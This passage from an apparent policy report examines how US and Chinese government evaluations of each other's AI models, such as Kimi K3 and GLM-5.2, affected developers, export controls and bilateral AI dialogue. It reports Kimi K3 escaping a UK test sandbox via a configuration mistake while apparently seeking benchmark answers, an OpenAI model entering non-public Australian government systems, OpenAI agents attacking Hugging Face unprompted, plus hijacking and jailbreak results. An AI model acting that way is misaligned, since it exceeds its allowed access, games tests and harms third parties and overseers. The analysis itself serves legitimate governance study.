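Moonshot's remedy doesn't closely match the published weakness either. The institutes had found that Kimi K3's safeguards never intervened, so the direct response would have been to add refusals or filters. Moonshot instead reduced the model's skill, although the same evaluation had found it less skilled than the best American models. The evaluation also didn't give Moonshot a standard of protection to aim for because, as TechInformed pointed out, the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards.

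Moonshot's argument for releasing the weights resembles how CAISI describes models. CAISI measures how many months a Chinese model trails the American frontier, and Moonshot justified its release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that were already at least three months old. A report meant to show that a Chinese model is behind can therefore help its developer argue that the model is safe to release. But people often make this argument about open weights, so Moonshot may not have taken it from CAISI.

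CAISI also assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, a kind of practice that Moonshot removed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only four weeks after CAISI's report, so it had probably done most of the training before the report came out. Still, the contrast with Moonshot suggests that an American test alone doesn't make a company cut its model's hacking skills.

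### Other pressures on Moonshot

Several other events in 2026 could explain the decision:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Reuters reports that Chinese officials are discussing export limits with AI companies |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment |
| 27 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3's weights |
| Early August | A report appears that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment |
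| 16 October | China publishes draft export controls on AI |
| 23 October | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro and its cyber limits |

Moonshot was also facing threats from Washington. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused the company of large-scale distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, according to Lawfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The White House also accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin. None of these complaints was about weak safeguards, but a company threatened with sanctions has a strong reason to look responsible.

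Independent researchers were also finding problems with Kimi K3. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, names Frontier Security as the source of the August report. During cybersecurity tests in the UK, the model used a configuration mistake to reach the internet, but caused no direct harm. Constantin reported that the model was looking for a benchmark's answers. Anzen Research, which describes its work as independent safety audits, wrote to Moonshot on 6 August and invited it to respond to Anzen's own audit of Kimi K3. The published audit still listed the response as pending.

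Real attacks may have mattered too. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Baptista linked Moonshot's announcement to growing concern among governments, companies and security researchers that AI will make hacking cheaper.

Beijing's draft export controls came out a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro, too late to explain the cuts, because Moonshot couldn't have retrained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in that time. But officials had already discussed possible limits on both open and closed models with Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report of 7 July, as summarised by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Moonshot could therefore have started preparing before CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3.

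Moonshot therefore very likely noticed the evaluation. The evidence doesn't show that Moonshot used the result, and it isn't enough to separate the evaluation's effect from those of the other pressures. The case for influence would be stronger if a later Kimi model refused the kind of attack-building tasks that Kimi K3 attempted.

### China's draft export controls

A draft from China's commerce ministry would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). It is the most important regulatory change to follow the American tests. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministry invited comments until 15 November.

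One part took effect immediately. Until the new list is final, companies must register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies to selling a technology abroad, licensing it to foreign users and transferring control of its owner to a foreign party.

The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Baptista reported that the stated reason is the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. CAISI and UK AISI had measured closely related skills in Chinese models, so the US and Chinese governments were worried about similar risks.

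The draft controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so they should not cover copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights weren't yet public when the draft appeared, so Moonshot had a reason to show that it wasn't releasing a hacking tool. It is less clear whether the controls would cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking.

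In answers to journalists reproduced in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described the draft as a routine revision aimed at no particular country and did not present it as a response to foreign tests. The spokesperson said the revision was meant to prevent loss of control and improper spread of the technology while protecting normal exchange, and that all major economies already had some export controls in these fields.

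American export policy is a more obvious influence on the controls Beijing was discussing than American testing. RANE noted that on 12 June the US Commerce Department had imposed controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. Less than a month later, Reuters reported that Beijing was discussing its own controls. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments after that report, so neither can have started the discussion, though they may have affected the final draft.

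China also had long-standing reasons of its own. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traced the government's thinking to Xi Jinping's 2014 principle that development and security depend on each other. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for both open-source AI and "security and controllability". Webster concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance the two. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, thought Beijing might introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models.

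Chinese officials already had domestic evidence of weak safeguards and didn't need CAISI's. *AI Safety in China #24* reported in 2025 that CAICT, the think tank inside the industry ministry, had found that most of the Chinese coding models it tested lacked sufficient protection against cyber misuse. A regulator would probably find it easier to act on those results than on a rival government's.

Chinese officials very likely noticed the American reports. But the ministry's explanation gives no sign that they used them, and the dates are evidence that the July evaluations did not prompt the controls.

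The same caution applies to China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Concordia AI covered it in its newsletter in September 2026, two months after CAISI's July reports, but the order of events doesn't establish a connection. If the framework cited a foreign score, that would show its drafters had noticed the result. Similar risk categories would be much weaker evidence, because Chinese, American and British researchers already borrow from one another's work.

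### Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 matches a published finding more closely than Moonshot's cuts do. CAISI reported on 17 July that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks when the request stated no malicious purpose. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments until then.

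Z.ai also began publishing cybersecurity scores, which it hadn't done for GLM-5.2. Four weeks after CAISI's report, it published GLM-5.3's scores on ExploitBench, which CAISI had used, and on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. The CyberGym score was 84.5%, higher than those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is the best evidence in these cases that a developer may have used an American evaluation, but marketing explains it about as well. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to be good at these tasks and wanted to compare it with the leading American models. The delay also had a precedent, since some American companies were already slowing releases over security risks. Z.ai said the reason was how capable GLM-5.3 was, and did not cite GLM-5.2 having been too compliant.

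Z.ai may not have considered it a defect that GLM-5.2 would build attacks. Hugging Face, the American model-sharing company, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. If its models had refused more requests, Z.ai could have lost some of the users who wanted them for security work.

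The delay also seems to have provided little protection. Anthropic's researchers later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is weaker evidence that developers respond to the other side's tests. Z.ai could have learned from DeepSeek's bad result in CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests, but DeepSeek should have had the strongest reason to fix the published weakness. CAISI's automated attacks still needed fewer attempts against its newer model, DeepSeek V4, than against GLM-5.2. DeepSeek may still have improved on its own earlier models, but the comparison does not support the idea that CAISI's publication caused Z.ai's progress.

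DeepSeek later became more open to outside testing. In November 2026, fourteen months after CAISI's first evaluation, Concordia AI published a risk assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. It covered jailbreaks, which CAISI had tested, as well as manipulation and resistance to shutdown, which CAISI hadn't reported on for DeepSeek. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter had discussed DeepSeek's work on another problem, reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

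DeepSeek's choice of subjects looks more like a response to safety research in general than an attempt to fix the weaknesses CAISI listed. The company may have wanted to answer CAISI with an assessment by a Chinese organisation, but the study's existence doesn't prove that. It does show that DeepSeek was willing to pay for outside scrutiny, which is a change whatever the reason.

### Have Americans acted on Chinese studies?

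The clearest American contact with a Chinese evaluator was the briefing that Concordia AI gave OpenAI staff in October 2026. The briefing covered China's approach to AI safety in general, and it is not evidence that OpenAI had read Concordia AI's scores for its models or changed a model because of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic did well on those tests, so they had little reason to respond. xAI had more to learn, because Concordia AI's first report found a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk for xAI's Grok models. A reply from xAI would show that it had noticed the finding. If xAI reran the honesty tests and Grok then improved on them while its other safety scores stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the study had contributed to the improvement.

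American developers may find the Chinese researchers' methods, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's automated cycle of attack and repair, more useful than the scores they report. An American company could adopt such a method without saying so, and a Chinese company could do the same with what it learns from CAISI. The lack of a citation is therefore only weak evidence that a developer ignored a study.

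American agencies could check their own results against Chinese studies, such as Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek. But CAISI had stopped publishing its research by the time that study appeared, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out if its staff used the study.

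## Do these evaluations make the other side defensive?

Chinese ministries have repeatedly rejected American accusations against Chinese AI companies, sometimes within a day, but no official Chinese reply to a CAISI test result is publicly known. So the evaluations don't seem to have made Beijing defensive. That could change if American politicians succeed in using the results to justify restrictions.

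A Chinese official who responds angrily to an American announcement may be reacting to a test result, a political statement or an accusation. Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench is a test result. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark that relying on foreign AI is dangerous is a political statement about a test result. An accusation is a claim that a company did something wrong, such as stealing technology, and it often comes with a threat of sanctions.

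### What Chinese officials have answered

| Date | American action | Official Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An unnamed official says DeepSeek helps China's military | Defence ministry calls it "slander and smear" |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI publishes its DeepSeek report, with Lutnick's statement | None known |
| April 2026 | Officials make accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property | Foreign ministry calls them "utterly groundless" |
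| 22 July 2026 | The White House accuses Moonshot of distillation | Commerce ministry rejects the charge on 27 July |
| 23 July 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI publish their Kimi K3 assessment | None known |
| 8 September 2026 | Three security agencies publish an advisory on distillation | Commerce and foreign ministries reject it by the next day |

Jiang (2025) reports in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* that the defence ministry was replying to a Reuters article. The foreign ministry's April comment appears in Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). It is less certain whether anyone in Beijing answered CAISI's other reports, because a short reply at a press briefing is easy to miss.

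Beijing's standard objections also predate the evaluations. In February 2025, more than seven months before CAISI's first report, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun opposed overstretching the concept of national security and politicising technology, according to MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek* (2025). Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025) reports that he was answering a question about the worldwide attention DeepSeek had attracted with its strong performance and low training costs, although several governments were restricting DeepSeek at the time. Similar language after a CAISI report would therefore be weak evidence that the report had provoked it.

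### A test and an accusation in the same week

The best comparison comes from late July 2026, when Moonshot faced an accusation and a test result within two days. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment on 23 July.

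Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to the accusation almost at once, joking on X that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the public releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson made the same argument about timing on 27 July, the date given in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

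The full statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), does not mention the assessment. The ministry accused Washington of "hegemonic behavior" and a double standard, saying that many American companies distil Chinese models too. It also said that some Chinese models already had world-leading capabilities and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

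Four days earlier, two governments had reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Disputing or even mentioning that result would have been awkward alongside the boast about world-leading models. The ministry was formally answering a reporter's question about distillation, but it chose to publish that exchange and not one about the test.

Moonshot isn't known to have replied to the assessment either, though its silence is weaker evidence, because companies that don't answer serious accusations probably wouldn't answer a benchmark score. Moonshot hadn't publicly addressed the accusation that it used banned chips, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary on ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek hadn't publicly responded to evidence of ties to China's military, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center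 for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai is known to have replied to CAISI's evaluation of its models, although a brief post in Chinese could have gone unnoticed abroad. DeepSeek could easily have objected in 2025 that CAISI hadn't tested its new V3.2 model, an omission that Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out.

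The lack of public complaints doesn't prove that nobody minded. Officials may have complained in private, or decided that a public reply would draw attention to weak safeguards. But Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on schedule, four days after the assessment, and Z.ai and Moonshot both released the weights of later models. A defensive company might have withheld its weights, which would have made further testing harder.

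### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The response from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) was longer and angrier than the July response. The ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique and said the US was using state power to protect a monopoly.

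The ministry threatened countermeasures only if the US used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese AI companies. The threat therefore did not extend to criticism or testing. In the same statement, the ministry offered "constructive and professional" discussions through the planned AI dialogue.

One of the ministry's complaints was that American companies' user agreements exclude customers from broad geographic areas, which also makes it harder for Chinese researchers to test American models. The ministry was asking for more access to American models, and it did not ask Americans to stop testing Chinese ones.

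The advisory named six Chinese companies and the American models that each had allegedly copied. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not answer these specific charges, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, and no company was publicly known to have answered them. The Next Web suggested that neither government wanted a detailed argument shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI. The same caution could explain official silence about test results.

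None of these rejections shows that evaluations provoke Beijing. An accusation of theft damages a company's reputation and can lead to sanctions, so a government has reason to answer it quickly. A low score is embarrassing at most, and a low score on hacking ability may even help a company defend releasing its model.

### How American officials presented the results

The 2025 DeepSeek report was the most likely to offend. Lutnick's statement about "adversary AI" was the second paragraph of NIST's announcement, well before the list of findings, so a Chinese engineer looking for the hijacking result had to read past the politics first. The next day, Lutnick posted that "allowing our adversaries to control AI" posed serious security risks.

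The announcement would not have been neutral even without Lutnick's words, because it reported that DeepSeek repeated "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives. A Chinese official could hardly agree with that, however politely the Americans phrased it, but could accept the hacking and hijacking results without conceding anything about the Party's narratives.

UK AISI and CAISI announced their assessment of Kimi K3 without a statement from Lutnick or any other politician. The distillation accusations still affected how people read it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested in its headline that distillation might explain the model's weak hacking results, though the two institutes had not mentioned distillation.

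Chinese readers may also suspect that politicians choose when results come out. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, gives a firsthand account of CAISI testing DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. It says the results then went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do. The delay shows that political appointees could hold back a finished evaluation, though it looks more like indecision than a plan to embarrass China.

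### How American politicians used the findings

American politicians wanted action on DeepSeek before CAISI published anything. On 1 August 2025, a group of senators wrote to Lutnick about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and the company's alleged support for Chinese intelligence (Senator Young's office, 2025). CAISI's September report gave such critics official figures to cite.

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the evaluation would win more support from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Axios judged that the evaluation could strengthen the position of members of Congress who favoured the ban. Axios also quoted the consultant Divyansh Kaushik, who compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids".

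The House Homeland Security Committee developed the same comparison in November 2026, in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen recalled that Congress had spent $5 billion removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, and warned that AI could follow the same course. Their evidence included NIST's finding that Z.ai's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They added that someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

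Lutnick had presented the weakness of Chinese models as a reason not to rely on them, and a year later the committees presented their growing strength as a danger. Both views can be reasonable, since a model can be easy to hijack and also good at hacking. But a Chinese company might conclude that no test result would satisfy Washington, which would leave it little reason to improve its scores for an American audience.

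Some people who cited the results wanted restrictions, but Khanna used the finding about Kimi K3's safeguards to argue that CAISI should keep studying and publishing.

### The proposal for an assessment within 72 hours

In June 2026, CNAS's *Red Lines* proposed a much faster and more political system. The Commerce Department would publish a national security risk assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, testing at least for hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Officials would announce in advance which developers they planned to test. Within 96 hours, they would share classified results across the government and, where appropriate, with allies.

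CAISI has never worked that fast. It published results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after release, on GLM-5.2 after 31 days, and on Kimi K3, with cyber tests only, after seven. Three days would leave little time to find errors in the set-up, and the developer could more easily dispute the result. CNAS wanted Congress to give CAISI $10–20 million a year for the task, which is one to two times its current budget.

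CNAS complained mainly that the existing reports had too little effect. By June 2026, the Commerce Department had released three, each weeks or months after CAISI finished the tests, with "no diplomatic promotion or policy action". CNAS proposed monthly meetings with allies, a common way of testing Chinese models, coordinated release of the results, and joint action against Chinese developers. Under such a system, a bad test result could be the first step towards sanctions.

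The *Just Security* article by the same author, published after the Kimi K3 assessment, links testing to restrictions more explicitly. It recommends testing Chinese models, turning the tests into standards, and using the results to decide which models and uses the Commerce Department should restrict. It argues that joint testing with allies would make restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism". A model from any country would count as safe if it met the standards, although the author thought no Chinese model would come close.

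This plan would reduce the trust that makes the tests valuable. A Chinese regulator can use a CAISI result more easily if it is only information than if it is also evidence in a case against a Chinese company. But the plan would also give Chinese developers a published standard and a commercial reason to meet it, which they don't have now.

CNAS also argued against treating test results as a race. It said that a long American lead encourages complacency and a short one encourages defeatism. It wanted testers to measure instead whether a Chinese model could do specific dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack on its own. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines follow the same principle. Reports of this kind might irritate Chinese readers less than a ranking would, though that was not CNAS's aim.

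### How Chinese media and scholars received the findings

Some of the coverage treated American results as good news for China. The American assessment of Kimi K3 found that the Chinese model was well behind, and Shen wrote in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post that this challenged Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese open-source AI.

On the mainland, 文化纵横 (*Wenhua Zongheng*), a journal of politics and culture, published a translation of the CNAS report. The news site Huxiu carried the translation on 2 September 2026, under a headline that called the report a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts. CNAS had written the report as a warning, and still put Chinese models three to twelve months behind American ones.

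The journal's introduction was more hostile than the headline. It called the report a product of confrontational thinking and said the report's talk of security threats would serve to lobby for suppressing China. It cautioned readers that the report did not represent objective facts and advised them to read it critically to understand how Americans think.

The translation still passed on some unflattering findings. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 had refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as comparable American models, although the translators specified that it was the American side that considered the requests harmful. But it left out a section on censorship and security that comes between the biology and industry sections in the original. That section included CAISI's scores for political bias and its finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to obey an attacker.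 The journal may have dropped the whole section, including the security finding, because the political material would be hard to print in China.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) circulates Chinese summaries of foreign writing on AI. The issue for 15–17 October 2025, two weeks after CAISI's DeepSeek report, summarised an American article on the AI race and a RAND Corporation study on governing frontier AI security (CISS, 2025). The summaries report the American arguments without attacking them. Chinese policy scholars evidently read this kind of material, but this doesn't show that they used CAISI's scores.

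In April 2026, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, showed a similar mixture of suspicion and interest. Xiao's article *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, which was about distillation rather than government testing, warned against letting "security narratives" become "tools of exclusion". Xiao distrusted Washington's motives but still cited an American measurement, Stanford University's AI Index, as "concrete evidence" that the gap between the two countries was narrowing, a finding that favoured China.

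Chinese opinion of the models themselves was also divided. Officials embraced Kimi K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, but some Chinese developers and technology commentators were much less convinced, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026). The sceptics could welcome a foreign test as a second opinion.

### American reactions to Chinese studies

There is no known comparable American protest against a Chinese study, although a minor one could have gone unnoticed. American companies and officials had little to protest because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did well on safeguards and no Chinese minister used the results to claim that American AI was dangerous.

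One American response was to dismiss Chinese testing as too weak. CNAS described the evaluations published by CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, as "cursory" and anonymised. That is a little unfair to the 2025 coding evaluation, which identified the developers. CNAS objected that CAICT revealed too little about Chinese models, not that it had treated American ones unfairly.

The lack of protest therefore doesn't show that Americans are more tolerant of criticism. A fair comparison would require a Chinese ministry to publish a report ranking American models below Chinese ones, with a minister's statement about the dangers of relying on American AI.

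### Does the tone make a difference?

If a harsh tone makes Beijing defensive, the DeepSeek report of 2025 should have drawn a stronger reaction than the Kimi K3 assessment of 2026. Neither drew a known official reply. The American accusations make the comparison more useful, because they also varied in tone:

| | Test result | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Heated language | DeepSeek report, September 2025: no known reply | White House charges against Moonshot, July 2026: rejected |
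| Technical language | Kimi K3 assessment, July 2026: no known reply | Distillation advisory, September 2026: rejected |

In these four cases, Beijing's response depended on whether the Americans alleged wrongdoing, not on how they phrased it. The September advisory was detailed, yet two ministries denounced it by the next day. Lutnick's language in 2025 was far more insulting, but it accompanied a test rather than an accusation.

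With only one case of each kind, this pattern is not proof. The two evaluations also differed in more than tone. They covered different companies, Britain co-published the second, and by then Beijing was calling for more dialogue with Washington on AI, which gave it a reason to avoid a quarrel. Even if Beijing answered a third of all CAISI reports, two chosen at random would both go unanswered about 44% of the time (⅔ × ⅔).

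Official replies are also a crude measure of defensiveness. If two reports both get no reply, an outsider can't tell whether one caused more resentment than the other. Tone may matter more to the people who decide whether to use the results. An engineer at Moonshot can rerun ExploitBench whatever Lutnick says, but a Chinese regulator would find it easier to cite CAISI's figures if they didn't come with remarks about adversaries.

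## Can published evaluations replace an agreed exchange between the two governments?

Published evaluations can replace only part of an agreed exchange. They work well for models that anyone can download, and they can continue when diplomats aren't talking. But the governments can't use them to cover models that a company keeps inside its laboratory, share a working attack safely, or warn each other of an accident within hours. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December they had published no rules for using it.

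### The official talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks specifically on AI risks. According to the White House, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official, objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

No second meeting followed, and neither government is known to have explained why. Their different aims probably contributed, since the US wanted to discuss risks while China treated export controls as part of the same subject. In late 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but the US then changed presidents, and the two countries spent much of 2025 in a trade war. Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* called the period after Geneva a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety.

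Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to begin within four to eight weeks and to aim at keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CAISI published all six of its known evaluations of Chinese models before that session, while Washington had no working AI dialogue with Beijing.

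Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Neither man's office tests models, so a serious discussion of test methods would need specialists from institutions such as CAISI and CAICT.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced commitments to hold another round of the dialogue and to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The commitments appear in separate American and Chinese statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The wording is nearly the same, except that the White House promised the next round "by" November and Beijing "in" November. The Chinese statement was one page long and light on detail, according to ABC News' *China and the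 US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### What happened in November

The American agenda included test methods. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). China's public summary of the planned dialogue mentioned only risks and benefits.

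In October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set out a more detailed Chinese agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "what the US and China will discuss at November's AI dialogue"). It expected the two sides to work on categories of risk and rules for reporting incidents, and to place AI within a wider framework of exchange. Someone close to the Chinese negotiating team told the account that time had been too short in September to deal with specifics. The list did not include test results, but categories of risk are closely related to test methods, because officials can't agree on what counts as a serious loss of control without some agreement on how to recognise one.

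After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was vaguer, saying that Xi had called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither government's account mentions testing or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but neither government's account uses the phrase "minimum guardrails", and it isn't clear what the guardrails would be.

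There is no public report that the promised round of the AI dialogue took place, and the leaders' meeting was a separate event. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments still hadn't announced a date for the round. On 24 November, a caption on an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen or afterwards, but the exchange on testing that Bessent expected has no known result.

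### Comparing publication with exchange

| Purpose | What published evaluations can do | What an agreed exchange could add |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of a dangerous capability | Warn everyone, usually after the model's release | Earlier and quieter notice |
| Compare test methods | Share public tests and settings | Explain conflicting results and agree on definitions |
| Cover closed or unreleased models | Test what the developer's service allows | Pass on results from testers with full access |
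| Report hazardous findings | Describe them in general terms | Deliver the details to someone who can use them safely |
| Report incidents | Explain them afterwards | Send an alert within hours |
| Answer questions and correct errors | Publish a revised report | Put the testers in direct contact |

A published evaluation can give early warning, as it did with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI reported on the model's hacking ability four days before Moonshot released the weights, which in principle gave the company and Chinese regulators a chance to delay the release. CAISI's other reports covered models that anyone could already download. A private notice might not have come sooner, because the testers would still have needed access to the model, but it would have let Beijing ask Moonshot for a delay without appearing to give in to American criticism.

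Published evaluations also reach people whom a government channel would leave out. If a free model can attack small company networks, a bank in Brazil can read about it and prepare. Criminals can read the same report, though once a model is public they can find out what it can do by testing it themselves.

Publication already allows much of the comparison of methods, since researchers in both countries use some of the same benchmarks and software. It is less useful when results conflict, as GLM-5.2's two American scores on ExploitBench do. Two testing teams in direct contact could compare their records of each attempt and find out where the runs diverged. They could also discuss what each score should mean. CAISI's eight-month lag describes how far a model is behind its competitors, while Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line marks a possible route to severe harm, and no formula converts one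 into the other.

### Models that outsiders can't reach

A laboratory's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. No tester in China could have discovered this incident by evaluating OpenAI's public models.

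An agreed exchange could in theory cover such models, but probably not in much detail. American companies give CAISI access to their models on the understanding that it will protect their secrets, and Chinese companies would want the same from their own government. The two governments might instead tell each other when a domestic model reaches a certain level on an agreed test.

The recipient couldn't check such messages. A government that admits that a model from one of its companies has escaped from a test is fairly easy to believe, because the report embarrasses the company and invites questions. But a government could say that all its country's unreleased models are safe whether or not that was true, so this assurance would be less informative than the public evaluations, which outsiders can at least rerun.

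If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, American testers would also need Chinese cooperation for results that they can now get by downloading a file.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

CAISI's dealings with OpenAI show how private contact can get security weaknesses fixed quickly. In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. CAISI gave OpenAI the details, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. Attackers could have used the method if CAISI had published it first, and OpenAI would have had to find the weaknesses itself if CAISI had published only a success rate.

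CAISI doesn't need an agreement between governments to send a similar report to Z.ai or Moonshot. But the company might distrust the report, and it couldn't fix copies of its weights that people had already downloaded. Some findings are also too risky to share. If a jailbreak works on both Chinese and American models, an American tester who reports it to a Chinese company also gives that company a way around American safeguards. Each side would therefore find it easiest to share weaknesses specific to the other's models.

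A related problem is that testers who share dangerous test questions may be training a rival's specialists. They also reveal what they can detect, which would help anyone trying to hide a model's abilities from them. Governments could avoid much of this risk by sharing scoring rules and results but keeping the questions secret.

### Incident notices

An evaluation measures what a model can do under conditions the tester has chosen. During an incident, officials need to know what a particular system is doing now and whether anyone ordered it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions. If a similar group attacked a Chinese company from American servers, Beijing could mistake the attack for a US government operation, and published benchmark scores would not show whether the government had ordered it.

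Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned before the Beijing summit that officials could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche made the same argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

Yuyuan Tantian listed what the rules would have to settle: which incidents count, how soon a government must report them, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel. Two recent cases show how hard it is to decide which incidents count. OpenAI's model entered an Australian system, and Kimi K3 reached the internet from a test in Britain. Neither case is known to have caused serious harm, and neither involved the other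 country directly. Limiting the rule to attacks on the other country would exclude both cases, but a rule broad enough to include them would probably produce frequent alerts.

The US and the Soviet Union faced a simpler version of this problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Their problem was simpler because both sides knew what a nuclear detonation was. The meaning of "loss of control" over an AI system is less clear, and the term could describe anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to one that copies itself onto other people's computers.

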